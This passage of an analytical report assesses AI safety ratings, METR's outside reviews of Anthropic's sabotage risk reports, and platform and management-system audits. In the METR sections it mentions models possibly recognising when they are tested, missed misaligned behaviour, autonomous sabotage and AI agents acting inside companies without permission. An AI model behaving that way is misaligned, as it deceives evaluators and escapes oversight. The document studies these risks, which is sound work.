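Changes between editions of the Index also need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score dropped only from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but its conduct may not explain the whole drop, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer had joined the panel, and xAI had not returned the survey.

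### The commonest gaps

Most companies have no stated process for finding kinds of risk they have not already listed. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. A developer may therefore test thoroughly whether its model helps with bioweapons and hacking but never look for dangers outside its list.

Companies also rarely define their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check. All 12 scored below 25% on this, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", so an auditor has no figure to test against.

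Independent checks inside the companies are scarce. Seven of the 12 frameworks do not mention internal audit, and only Anthropic's describes a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

The Index's reviewers graded companies most harshly on existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+. The Future of Life Institute also reports that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models assessed. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model. Almost no companies had independent experts review their safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time, so the results came too late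 to inform the decision to give staff access.

### What the companies object to

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Its customers can download a model and build in the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine it. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer still controls the model. It does not explain why Mistral has no framework after promising at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Meta has also released open models, and it has published a framework.

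Axios also points out that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Someone who thinks these risks are remote would probably give existential safety less weight, which would raise the leading companies' scores. Two of the 37 indicators are hard to defend as measures of safety. One is whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could oppose such a ban and still manage its models carefully.

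OpenAI responded to the 2025 edition by telling Euronews (2025) that it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models rigorously, internally and with independent experts. The institute cannot settle such disputes, because it has to assume companies' official reports are true and often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one.

Google DeepMind objected to SaferAI's earlier ratings in 2025, saying they did not reflect all its safety work, according to Semafor. Stelling and colleagues deliberately exclude such work, arguing that a research paper may describe a single experiment, while a framework commits the company to continuing, and that counting papers would favour companies that publish a lot. Their scores therefore measure companies' promises fairly well but their practice poorly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

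The two sets of scores are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute based its frameworks section on SaferAI's indicators. Both are also partly out of date. After Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise to pause from its policy, and Google DeepMind revised its framework.

### Reviews with access to private evidence

None of the 12 companies promises in its framework to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are therefore worth close attention, because METR saw private material and published its disagreements.

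The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could judge whether Anthropic was hiding anything important from the public. METR agreed with the overall conclusion.

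METR reviewed two versions of the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and another it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the later version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It was concerned that the model may recognise when someone is testing it and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour, but it still considered the risk low.

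The disagreements were sharper over whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little such risk relied partly on a survey. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that people answer such surveys unreliably. It had evidence of this from an experiment it published in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

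METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. If AI did 80% of a project's work almost instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, the project could finish up to five times faster, even though the AI could not fully replace any researcher. Evidence that a model cannot fully replace a researcher would therefore not rule out a large speedup.

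On both occasions in 2026, Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published one review of the existing version and another that accounted for the expected changes. METR promised a further update if the final wording affected its opinion. This is reasonably good evidence that outside review can improve a company's arguments, but not that it changed a decision about a model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, more than a month before METR published its assessment of the sabotage report (2026). METR published its review of automated research on 8 May (METR, 2026), and that review did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

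METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the approach to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate without permission. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to guess whether the redacted passages contained the most serious findings.

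All this access still depends on the companies' cooperation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### Platform audits and management certificates

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a larger body of audits. The biggest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and any that do not get a fully positive result have a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The first reports came out in late 2024, so researchers have had time to examine them.

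Most of that research is about the quality of the audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the methods in four reports, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's of TikTok. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) discusses how auditors should sample posts and judge whether they are legal. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests whether Instagram's compliance data are consistent, which is a useful check because if a platform gives two different totals for the same removals, at least one is wrong. None of these studies measures whether users encountered less harm after an audit, which would require comparing platforms before and after an audit, or audited platforms with similar unaudited ones.

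X was already subject to these yearly audits when Grok flooded it with sexualised images, so a platform can go through the audits and still launch a feature with grossly inadequate safeguards. Even so, the audits may have prevented other problems, and an auditor looking back over the previous year cannot check a feature that does not exist yet.

The effect of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is hard to measure for a similar reason. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so a lower rate of incidents among certified companies would not show that certification caused it. Researchers have dealt with this problem in workplace safety, where they can count injuries. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard. They found that safer workplaces were more likely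 to seek certification, and that certification itself reduced illnesses and injuries by about 20%. Whether this result carries over to AI is uncertain, because a job applicant rejected by a biased tool may never know the tool was responsible, and the harm goes unrecorded.

### Compliance, documents and harm

xAI's record shows why an audit of compliance can miss the point. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A compliance review could have caught that. But xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. An auditor who checked Grok 4 against the final text would have found no threshold for it to cross, even though the model was exactly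 as capable as before.

A better framework does not guarantee less harm either. In the Index, the three companies with the best frameworks also did best on current harms, but the pattern does not hold among the others. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and earned a C- on current harms, while Meta and xAI have frameworks and earned a D- and an F. One reason is that frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, so even an excellent one might not have stopped Grok from undressing people in images. The harm grades are also uncertain because they combine benchmark results with publicly reported incidents, so a company may look worse simply because it attracts more lawsuits and press coverage.

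In New York, an employer can comply with Local Law 144 by posting a ratio of 0.60, and an employer with no posted audit may be using a fair tool or none at all. Neither the ratio nor the lack of an audit shows how many people were denied a job they should have got. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) comes closer to that question by requiring a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but a study limited to employees would leave out the applicants a tool had rejected.
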